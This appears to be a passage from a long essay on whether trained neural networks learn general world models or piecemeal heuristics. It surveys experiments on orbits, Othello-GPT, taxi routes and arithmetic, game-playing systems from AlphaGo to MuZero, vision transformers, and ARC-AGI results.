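Richens and colleagues conclude from their result that if general competence requires an accurate world model, then training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning such a model, and possibly much harder. They point out that the real world is open-ended and complex, and that data about it are limited. Where learning an accurate model isn't feasible, an agent can't be guaranteed to succeed at long tasks. It will have to keep learning as it acts, and only as fast as it can gather experience.

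A model of a random process can be perfectly accurate, as when it gives each side of a fair die a probability of one in six. The difficulty here is the amount of data needed to learn the probabilities. Estimating our door's probability to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes over 300 pushes. A robot that treated each of 1,000 doors separately would need more than 300,000 pushes.

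If the robot assumed that all doors of the same make behave alike, it could learn about them all from the first few hundred pushes. It would then have an abstract model, built with an inductive bias. The theorem limits how wrong such an assumption can be, because a robot with a badly mistaken model of the doors could not meet the standard for goals that depend on them. If one of the thousand doors were jammed, the robot might still do well with the other 999, and its competence would be patchy in the way Lu and colleagues describe.

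## Experiments on what trained networks learn: general laws or piecemeal rules

An agent can meet the conditions of the theorem on general agents and still store its knowledge as thousands of piecemeal rules. To test whether real networks do this, researchers train them on data from a world with known laws, then look for those laws in the networks' behaviour or internal activity.

Planetary orbits suit this purpose because people could predict them before anyone found the general law behind them. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also explains falling apples and the tides.

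### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits, as Kepler did, would also arrive at something like Newton's laws. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an average squared error one step ahead about 6,000 times smaller than that from assuming each planet stays where it was.

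In Newton's mechanics, the state of a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies, which determine what happens next. A network that had learned these mechanics should rely on the state when it learns a new task about orbits. Vafa and colleagues test for this with an "inductive bias probe", which examines how a network extrapolates from a few examples. Given the no-free-lunch theorems, this reveals the network's assumptions.

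The probe is easiest to follow in a smaller world that they also studied, where a counter moves along a row of five squares. The network reads lists of moves (left, right or stay) that always start from the first square. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end on the second square, so they lead to the same state. The probe then works like this:

1. Label each square 0 or 1 at random.
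2. Make a small set of examples, each pairing a list of moves with the label of the square where it ends.
3. Train a copy of the network further on these examples.
4. Record what the copy predicts for lists of moves outside the examples.
5. Repeat with new random labels, for 100 sets of examples in all.
6. Check whether lists that end on the same square get the same prediction from each copy, and whether lists that end on different squares often get different ones.

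Both checks are necessary, because a network that always gave the same answer would pass the first one perfectly. On each check, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than an uninformative network. The transformer scored only 0.48 and 0.68 in this world, even though its top prediction was always a legal move. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory after every move, scored 0.78 and 0.92. A running memory is well suited to tracking a counter, so part of the bias seems to come from the network's design.

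For orbits, Vafa and colleagues replaced the random labels with simple functions of the state. They compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

### Five samples, five laws of gravity

They also tested for Newton's law of gravitation itself:

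force = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network further to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, then used a program to search for a short formula that described its predictions. They ran the search on five samples and got five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law in the oracle's predictions every time.

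Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of a compact world model. The experiment strongly supports the claim that the network had not learned Newton's law in a form it could reuse, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics. The five samples were random draws from the same collection of solar systems, so a network with separate rules for separate kinds of system would have used much the same mixture of rules in each sample. The formulas may differ only because no short formula fits the predictions well, in which case the search would find a different poor fit each time.

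The network might also have learned some other general model. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the probe can test only for a world model the researcher specified in advance.

### From fitted curves to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure and found that adding three assumptions was enough to change the result.

The first is that space is smooth. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, as if it were a word. At the start of training, the network represents neighbouring bins no more similarly than distant ones, so it has to learn from the data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues found that a linear readout of the trained network's internal codes for the bins accounted for only 86% of the variation in position. Points on a circular orbit came out as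 four blurred clusters. A network without an accurate map cannot reliably work out the distances on which the force depends.

In a simpler world with a single oscillating coordinate, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins:

unexplained variation ≈ 0.52 × (number of bins)^1.33 ÷ (number of training tokens)^1.15

By this formula, a network needs about 2.2 times as much data to compensate for doubling the number of bins. Giving it the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem. But tokens are not always a handicap. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) found that, in a small artificial world, the network's internal record of the state was about equally good with either kind of input.

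With ordinary numbers, small errors grow when the network predicts many steps ahead, because it has to use its own predictions as input. Eventually the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit this growth because every prediction has to land in one of them. Liu and colleagues therefore added an assumption of stability by putting random noise into the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect input. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every data set size they tried.

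The network still did not settle on forces. It could see 100 past positions, and its internal activity closely tracked the shape of the ellipse. The third assumption, locality in time, changed this. Liu and colleagues let the network see only the last two positions, which are enough to predict the next one if the network can work out the acceleration:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

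For example, suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is also 1, and each time step is 0.2. The planet was at (0.98, −0.20) one step ago and is now at (1, 0). If it kept its velocity, it would move to (1.02, 0.20) in the next step. The sun's pull subtracts 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 from the first coordinate, which puts the planet at (0.98, 0.20), back on the circle.

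The table gives the share of variation that the best linear readout of each network's activity could explain.

| Positions the network could see | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% | about 90% |
| 2 | about 90% | 99.9% |

The two figures of 90% are less impressive than they look. On a circular orbit the force always points from the planet to the sun, so anyone who knows the planet's position already knows a lot about the force. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) recommends comparing any such readout with a floor (how well simple inputs already predict the quantity) and a ceiling (how well all the inputs together could predict it). If the floor were 85% and the ceiling 100%, a score of 90% would be only a third of the way from floor to ceiling.

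These orbits fit both methods equally well, because Newton's law implies Kepler's ellipses for a single planet orbiting a fixed sun. More orbits of the same kind would not have favoured either method. This is a simple example of the argument's second premise, that the data fit several models. The third premise also holds here, because the researchers' limit on the network's input determined which model it learned.

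The network that fitted ellipses had also learned a general model rather than a piecemeal rule, because an ellipse describes every orbit in the data with a few numbers. But this model has a narrower range than the law of force, which would still apply if a second star passed by and the planet's path were no longer an ellipse.

### Whether the three assumptions are specific to physics

Liu and colleagues consider their assumptions minimal, and the assumptions are weaker than those in some earlier work. For example, in 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in.

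Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for almost anything people measure on a continuous scale, but not for telephone numbers, where neighbouring values have nothing in common. Noise in the training data could help any system that uses its own predictions as input. Liu and colleagues had to try several levels to find the right amount of noise, so adding it is rather like a training trick.

Locality is the most specific of the three. It holds in much of physics but often fails in language, where a pronoun can refer to a name from several pages earlier. Even in physics, limiting the network to two positions works only when they are enough to determine everything important about the present state. They were enough in these simulations because the sun always had the same mass. Two positions show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly the sun pulls on it. If the sun's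 mass varied between systems, as in the 2025 simulations, the network would need at least a third position.

The researchers chose the limit because they knew which law they hoped to find. An AGI in an unfamiliar world could try several limits and compare the results, but it would need a way to choose among them. If it had chosen by prediction error, it would have picked the ellipses, because the network that saw more positions predicted more accurately. More positions help because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise in any one of them.

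### Othello-GPT, 2022 to 2024

Work on the board game Othello had already raised the question of whether networks learn general laws or piecemeal rules. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only lists of squares, with no board or rules. Its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, they trained another copy on data that left out every game beginning with one particular move of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

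They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read the board from the network's internal activity. At the best layer, the probe misread 1.7% of squares, compared with about 25% when it was trained on an untrained network. When they altered the activity until the probe read a different board, the network's predictions changed to suit the new board. So the network was using this information, as the stricter definition of a world model requires.

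A simpler, linear probe for black and white discs had failed, getting more than 20% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear probe works very well if it is trained instead to identify discs that belong to the player about to move. Garg rechecked the claim against a floor, and it held up best in this form. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for the wrong description.

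*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found many local rules in how the network works out the board. One rule is that if someone has played on A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors. The researchers also found 610 neurons that each respond almost exclusively to patterns that make one particular move legal. They could not rule out that the network also uses a single compact algorithm, but thought this unlikely.

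So Othello-GPT seems to have an abstract model of the board and to compute it with piecemeal rules. Readers who commented on the report suggested that this is because the network has only eight layers, while working out the board by replaying the game can take 60 steps in sequence. Making many local checks at once may be close to the best that a network with so few layers can do. One reader added that even a tidy program would look like many unrelated checks if a computer ran all of its steps in parallel. If this is right, the rules are partly a shortcut for approximating the board, and a network with more steps available might not need them.

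Vafa and colleagues also applied their 2025 probe to Othello. A transformer already trained on the game scored no better than one that started from scratch. The trained networks tended to treat different boards as alike if they allowed the same moves, and predicting legal moves requires no finer distinction. But when the researchers trained both transformers to report which colour had more discs, the first was right 96% of the time and the second 75%. The first had evidently learned a good deal about the board that the probe did not detect.

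### New York taxi routes, 2024

Vafa, Chen and colleagues had earlier shown, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), why legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks any column would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

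The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips through Manhattan. Almost every turn the networks predicted was legal, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal turns chosen at random. The table shows how often the network still completed a valid route.

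| Routes used in training | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes under varied traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

A network that had learned the map would have found a new route to the destination. The network trained on random walks usually found one, although a map reconstructed from its routes still contained impossible streets. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa explains a similar result for Othello: random play includes bad moves that a champion would never make.

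The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the network trained on random walks was about 17 times as large as the one trained on shortest routes and had about 40 times as much data. But the network trained under varied traffic was as large as the random-walk network and had about 14 times as much data as the shortest-route network, yet detours affected it even more than they affected the shortest-route network. The variety of the routes therefore looks like the main cause of the difference.

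### Arithmetic in language models

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models answer problems such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, one neuron responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes all the answers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each narrows the answer only slightly, but their effects add up. For example, a rule for results between 150 and 180 and a rule for results that end in 8 would together leave only 158, 168 and 178.

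About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce the correct answers, and 91% of them fitted a recognisable rule of this kind. To check that the rules matter, the researchers switched neurons off. In another of the models, Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 25 most relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, while switching off the same number at random reduced it far less. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because it is neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table of answers.

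*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes a related rule for addition. Language models write the leftmost digit first, but carries start on the right, so the models look one digit ahead. Looking only one digit ahead misses the carry in 147 + 255. The hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9, so there seems to be nothing to carry, but the units add up to 12, which raises the tens to 10 and the hundreds to 4.

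Both studies concern answers that a model gives without writing out any steps. Nikankin and colleagues point out that their models receive a number like 226 as a single token and so cannot easily use the digit-by-digit method that children learn. A model that reads separate digits might work differently.

Later work suggests that such rules are common and not tied to one way of stating a problem. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) finds that in three Llama models, these neurons mostly follow the same rules whether a problem is written in symbols, words or computer code. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that models use separate rules for numbers and units when comparing quantities such as 2 kilometres and 900 metres.

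### Newer and larger systems

The networks in the orbit experiments were all small by current standards, but Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked it to fill in the remaining force values. Most of the results were poor, and the formulas that fitted them were not Newton's. But the prompt never said that the numbers were forces, and the test covered only five solar systems. Newton's law was certainly in these models' training data, so the test shows only that they did not recognise where to apply it.

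Systems that learn a world model for control have a similar weakness. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested LeWorldModel, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on simple simulated machines, such as a pole balanced on a moving cart. Each system predicted its own internal summary of the scene several steps ahead, and the researchers compared that prediction with the summary the system computed from the images that actually followed. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even though their predictions were poor after a few steps. LeWorldModel, which relies on its predictions to plan, did not predict well enough to earn high rewards.

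Part of the trouble was that the systems' summaries recorded positions well but velocities less well, especially when the input was images. A single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is falling. When the researchers supplied the true positions and velocities instead of images, the predictions stayed accurate for longer. So part of the systems' difficulty was inferring the state from images, not only learning the laws that govern it.

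Other results are more favourable to general models. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports that video models trained only to predict pixels reproduce physical laws "to varying degrees". In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural-network chess program. In some positions the network represents the best moves for later turns, and its choice of move depends on these representations. This looks more like planning ahead than like a collection of rules about the current position.

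### What prediction rewards

Benjamin Spiegel argues in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025) that networks learn piecemeal rules because of their training objective. Training a network to predict the next token rewards only what helps with that prediction. If something easier to learn than a world model is enough to predict the next token, the network will probably learn that instead.

Spiegel illustrates this with the sentence "The fridge is in the apple". People know it is wrong because they know how big fridges and apples are. A language model could reject it with a special rule of grammar that allows "the apple" to be in "the fridge" but not the reverse. With enough text, it could learn such a rule for every pair of objects without representing their sizes. Spiegel doubts that Othello-GPT is a good guide to language models, because a list of moves fully determines the board, but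 there is no reason to think that descriptions in words fully determine the physical world.

The orbit experiments support part of this argument. The network that fitted ellipses predicted better than the one that computed forces, so rewarding prediction alone would not have led to Newton's law. The general preference for simple functions that researchers have found in neural networks was not enough to produce it either.

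However, what is easiest to learn depends on the data. Memorised habits are enough for a taxi that always takes the shortest route but of little use on random walks. As the range of situations grows, learning a separate rule for each becomes harder than learning the structure the situations share. Spiegel's argument is therefore strongest for networks that learn from a narrow range of examples, whereas an AGI would need to learn from a wide range.

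Others could attribute the failures to small models, narrow data and weak probes. The taxi routes are good evidence that narrow data matter, and the linear probes of Othello-GPT show that the wrong probe can miss a model that is there. The evidence that size matters is weaker. When trained on shortest routes, a network with 1.5 billion parameters handled detours no better than a smaller one, and Nikankin and colleagues found the same bag of heuristics in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

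One network's failure to find a law does not show that all networks must fail. In the orbit experiments that Vafa and colleagues published in July 2025, a transformer trained only on orbits did not learn to represent gravitational forces. By the following February, Liu and colleagues had trained one that did, though on simpler orbits and with assumptions chosen to help it. But a network that represents one force in a world with one planet does not show that every skill of an AGI could come from general models.

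## The record of systems built with more and fewer built-in assumptions

Liu and colleagues had to add assumptions before their network would represent forces. The engineers behind several of AI's best-known successes instead removed assumptions that people had designed, and their systems got better.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that can use more computation eventually overtake methods built around human knowledge. Researchers usually work as if their computing power were fixed, which leaves human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halved every two years, the same budget would buy about 1,000 times as much after 20 years.

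In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton recommends building in only methods for discovering things, above all search and learning. His argument therefore opposes building in piecemeal rules or detailed knowledge of a subject. It does not imply that a learner can do without an inductive bias, and the counting proofs show that no learner can.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo had relied largely on millions of moves by human experts, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017). The paper introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself.

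AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position as input, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. Before each move, a search program uses these figures to explore promising lines of play, and it usually finds a better move than the one the network rated highest. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games, which makes the next round of search stronger.

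After three days of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, so that match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had much the same algorithm and network but also used human games and hand-designed features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11.

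*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) removed an assumption about Go that had been built into AlphaGo Zero. A Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero had turned every training position into eight. Chess has no such symmetry, because pawns move only forwards. The new program, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without using symmetry in any of them.

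AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40, but it had trained on 21 million games, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million. This fits the idea that dropping an assumption increases the data a system needs, though the two training runs differed in other ways.

In chess, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, a champion program. Stockfish scored positions by hand-designed features such as king safety and pawn structure, and used many special rules to decide which lines of play to skip. AlphaZero had none of these features or rules built in, though it may have learned piecemeal rules of its own, as Othello-GPT did. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

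AlphaZero's search still used the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that replaced all three uses with a learned model. One part of the model turns the board into an internal summary, another predicts how a move would change that summary and what immediate reward it would bring, and a third predicts the best move and the likely result.

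MuZero's summary of the board is an abstract world model because it can leave out whatever doesn't help with the predictions MuZero is trained to make. Training doesn't require the summary to match the board or to contain enough information to redraw it. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go.

MuZero also set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari video games. A version trained on Ms. Pac-Man without planning learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. But MuZero needed 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. A version designed to learn from less data used 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play. Its median score was about seven times that of human testers, compared with 20 times for the full version.

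| Program | What its designers removed | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games, hand-designed features | Rules, tree search, symmetries of Go, a network shaped like the board |
| AlphaZero | Symmetries of Go | Rules, tree search, a network shaped like the board, random exploration scaled to the usual number of legal moves |
| MuZero | Rules inside the search | Legal moves in the current position, tree search, a network shaped like the board |

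DeepMind's successive Go programs all used search. Go has too many lines of play for any computer to examine them all, so search is an approximation that explores only some of them. On the rating scale DeepMind used, a player 200 points ahead wins about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master, but without search its rating fell by 2,130 points, which made it slightly weaker than the first AlphaGo.

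Results in games are weaker evidence about AGI than their breadth suggests. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, so the general training method produced specialized systems. Even MuZero learned by playing in software that enforced the rules and reported the result, and it could start another game whenever it needed more data.

### From hand-designed features to transformers

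Computer vision went through a similar change, and researchers have measured more directly how much extra data systems need when less is built in. Until 2012, the leading image-recognition systems relied on features designed by engineers. SIFT, for example, summarises a patch of an image by the directions in which its brightness changes. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, each program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. AlexNet, a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed features.

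AlexNet learned its features from about 1.2 million labelled photographs, but its design included the strong assumption that nearby pixels belong together and a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. It was a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image. A filter three pixels square has nine adjustable weights for a black-and-white image, while a layer with a separate weight for every pair of positions in an image of 224 by 224 pixels would need 2.5 billion.

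In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google dropped most of this assumption in a network called the Vision Transformer. It cuts the image into patches, usually 16 pixels wide, and any patch can influence any other from the first layer on. The network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. How it compared with convolutional networks depended on how many images both had trained on:

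| Training images | Better design |
|---|---|
| 1.3 million | Convolutional network |
| 14 million | About equal |
| 300 million | Transformer |

When trained on subsets of the largest collection, the transformer did much worse than a convolutional network with 9 million images but better with 90 million. With all 300 million, the best transformer reached 88.6% on ImageNet, about one percentage point more than a large convolutional network trained on the same images.

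Hugo Touvron and colleagues later trained a transformer of the same design on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone and raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%, largely by cropping, distorting and blending the images during training. This teaches the network that such changes don't alter an image's content. People chose those changes, just as they choose the crops on which LeJEPA depends, so part of the assumption had moved from the network's design into its training data.

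The transformer also had some built-in knowledge of images, since its designers chose to cut them into square patches. The photographs came with labels, so people had already decided which categories were worth learning.

### The ARC puzzles and core knowledge

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued against judging intelligence by skill at a task, because engineers can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, given the knowledge it started with and how much experience it has had.

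A comparison between people and machines is then fair only if both start with similar assumptions. Chollet took his list of assumptions from research on infants, which suggests that people have a few kinds of "core knowledge" from birth or soon after. They expect objects to hold together and persist, and they expect agents to pursue goals. They also have a basic sense of number and geometric relations such as inside and outside. Chollet thought every learner needs some assumptions because of the no-free-lunch theorems. He thought these were general enough to help with almost anything a person might have to learn.

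His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on small coloured grids. Each puzzle has a hidden rule. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after the rule has changed them, and must then apply the rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, light-blue lines divide an otherwise black grid into nine boxes, and the solver has to colour the boxes like this:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
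| black | red | black |
| yellow | magenta | green |
| black | blue | black |

The boxes vary in size from one grid to the next, so copying colours pixel by pixel doesn't work. A person quickly sees boxes instead of pixels and notices that a box's colour depends on its position. The examples also fit countless other rules, such as one that makes an exception for grids of the new grid's size, but people rarely consider those.

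### Solving puzzles by compression

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, tried to solve ARC-AGI puzzles by preferring short descriptions, much as Solomonoff induction does. Their program, CompressARC, has no pretraining. For each puzzle, it creates a small new network with 76,000 parameters and trains it only on that puzzle.

The network turns random numbers into coloured grids. Training looks for numbers and network settings that reproduce the known grids from as little information as possible:

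description length ≈ bits to specify the numbers + bits to correct the known grids

The second term is the network's log loss on the known grids, which is small when the network assigns a probability near one to each pixel's true colour. The missing grid needs no corrections because the program isn't given the correct version. The network fills it in using the same information it needed to describe the known grids, and CompressARC takes the result as its answer.

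On the puzzle with the nine boxes, the network had copied the light-blue lines after 50 training steps. By step 200, it was filling areas between the lines with single colours, and by step 350 most boxes had the right colour. Liao and Gu then looked at where the finished network stored its information. Of the 18 arrays of numbers it could use, 14 had become empty. The other four included the positions of the lines and a table that matched colours to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule. This run was lucky, because in some repeats one of the four necessary arrays also emptied, and the program then usually failed.

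CompressARC solved 20% of the puzzles in the public evaluation set, taking about 20 minutes for each. An ordinary image network that also trained on only one puzzle at a time solved 0.75%. This shows how much a learner can do with very little data, but not that compression deserves all the credit, because Liao and Gu "heavily engineered" their network to suit the puzzles. Among other things, they built in:

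- equal treatment of all colours, rotations and reflections until the puzzle itself distinguishes them
- separate storage for facts about rows, columns, colours and directions
- operations that shift a pattern by one pixel or carry it across the grid

The researchers used a separate set of training puzzles to help design these features. The network's abilities closely follow its design. For instance, it can usually extend a pattern a short way but not a long way.

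The program also uses approximations. Searching all short programs would take too long, so it adjusts a network gradually, and it estimates the length of a code instead of constructing it, which would take exponential time. As a training trick, Liao and Gu give errors in the known grids more weight than the description length calls for, because this worked well. They did avoid writing a separate rule for each kind of puzzle.

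### Frontier models on the three versions of ARC

Large language models, trained on vastly more data, solve nearly all of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% in December 2024. Chollet and others have since made two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, also uses grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, in which players must work out what the controls do and what the goal is by playing.

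ARC Prize's *Results*, published by the organisation that runs the tests, lists these scores from October and November 2026:

| Model and date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2, 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small, 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
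| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

The last two rows show that a model can be good at the grid puzzles and still fail at nearly all the games. In March 2026, Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* calls one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model". The models could see what an action had done but drew the wrong conclusions about how the game worked.

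By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had largely overcome this. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how it kept notes on each game's objects and rules and on its own plans, in a compact shorthand it had made up. When it could also write and run code, it built a simulator for a maze game and compared the simulator's predictions with what happened. It needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels.

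The result supports the claim that a capable agent builds abstract models, and suggests that it can build them from little experience of a new world. But the score depended on the surrounding software. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% when it could carry forward only its written notes, and 99.9% when it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed goals and no element of chance, and does not regard the result as proof of AGI.

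The source of a system's core knowledge matters to Chollet's argument. CompressARC's designers put theirs in by hand. A language model can pick up ideas about objects and counting from enormous amounts of text and images, and possibly from practice on similar puzzles. Such a model learns a new game from little data only because it has already learned so much else. So the assumptions do not have to be built in, though the earlier learning must itself have relied on some inductive bias.

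### Easy questions that the best models still get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

The questions come in families of four close variants. The average score of the five best models fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across variants and repeated tries. Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time has only an 89% chance of getting four independent questions right. Still, people expect perfect consistency on tasks like these. Given several tries, each of the five models solved at least one variant in every family, so they seldom lacked the ability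 altogether.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

This pattern would make sense if human vision had useful assumptions that the models lack, if the models had trained on fewer suitable images, or if they lost detail when converting images into tokens. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. Its error rates are also not typical of easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

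### Whether language models are enough

The argument over what to build next is partly about which assumptions are missing. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, says that scaling up language models will not lead to human-level AI. He thinks a system should predict abstract summaries of what will happen, as a JEPA does, and use those predictions to plan. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes an early success for this approach, a robot that moved unfamiliar objects on command.

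Supporters of explicit world models often point to how little experience people need. One learner in Florida qualified for a driving test after 50 supervised hours, or 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, over 100,000 times as far. The comparison leaves out the years the learner had already spent learning how things move, as well as an inherited brain shaped by evolution. But it does show that something other than hours of driving makes the task easier for people.

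Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training a large language model amounts to "learning a world model". According to Mint, the reasoning is that a network can compress the contents of the internet into a few hundred gigabytes only if it finds the principles behind them. The standard example of a learned world model is Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objects that language models are "wordsmiths in the dark", able to describe the physical world without a grounded understanding of it. Sutskever has since become less confident in scale alone and says that the field has returned to an "age of research".

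Advocates of explicit world models disagree about what kind to build, and their designs build in different assumptions about what a world consists of. Google's Project Genie generates video of a world the user can explore, but its simulations begin to break down after a minute. Li's company, World Labs, builds complete three-dimensional spaces that stay consistent when the user looks away. LeCun thinks both preserve too much detail, and wants models that would work for legal documents as well as for rooms.

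The results on the ARC games support Sutskever's side on one point, since GPT-6 Astra produced explicit world models that nobody had designed for it. But they don't show that explicit models are unnecessary. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a system in which a language model can have a world model written as a program and tested against what has happened so far. Tycho scored 100% on the public games in July 2026, when the best unaided models scored about 30% on a separate, partly private set. It is still an open question whether engineers have to supply the machinery for building such models or whether general training will produce it. Simple games also cannot settle Li's objection, which concerns the physical world.

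### What removing assumptions can show

When a system works without a certain assumption, it shows that the assumption was avoidable for that task. Such results have surprised experts more than once. Records of human games turned out to be unnecessary for learning Go, and convolution for recognising photographs. But in every case the engineers compared one set of assumptions with a smaller set. No experiment of this kind can produce a system with no assumptions, and a long run of successful removals is not evidence that the last assumption can be removed too.

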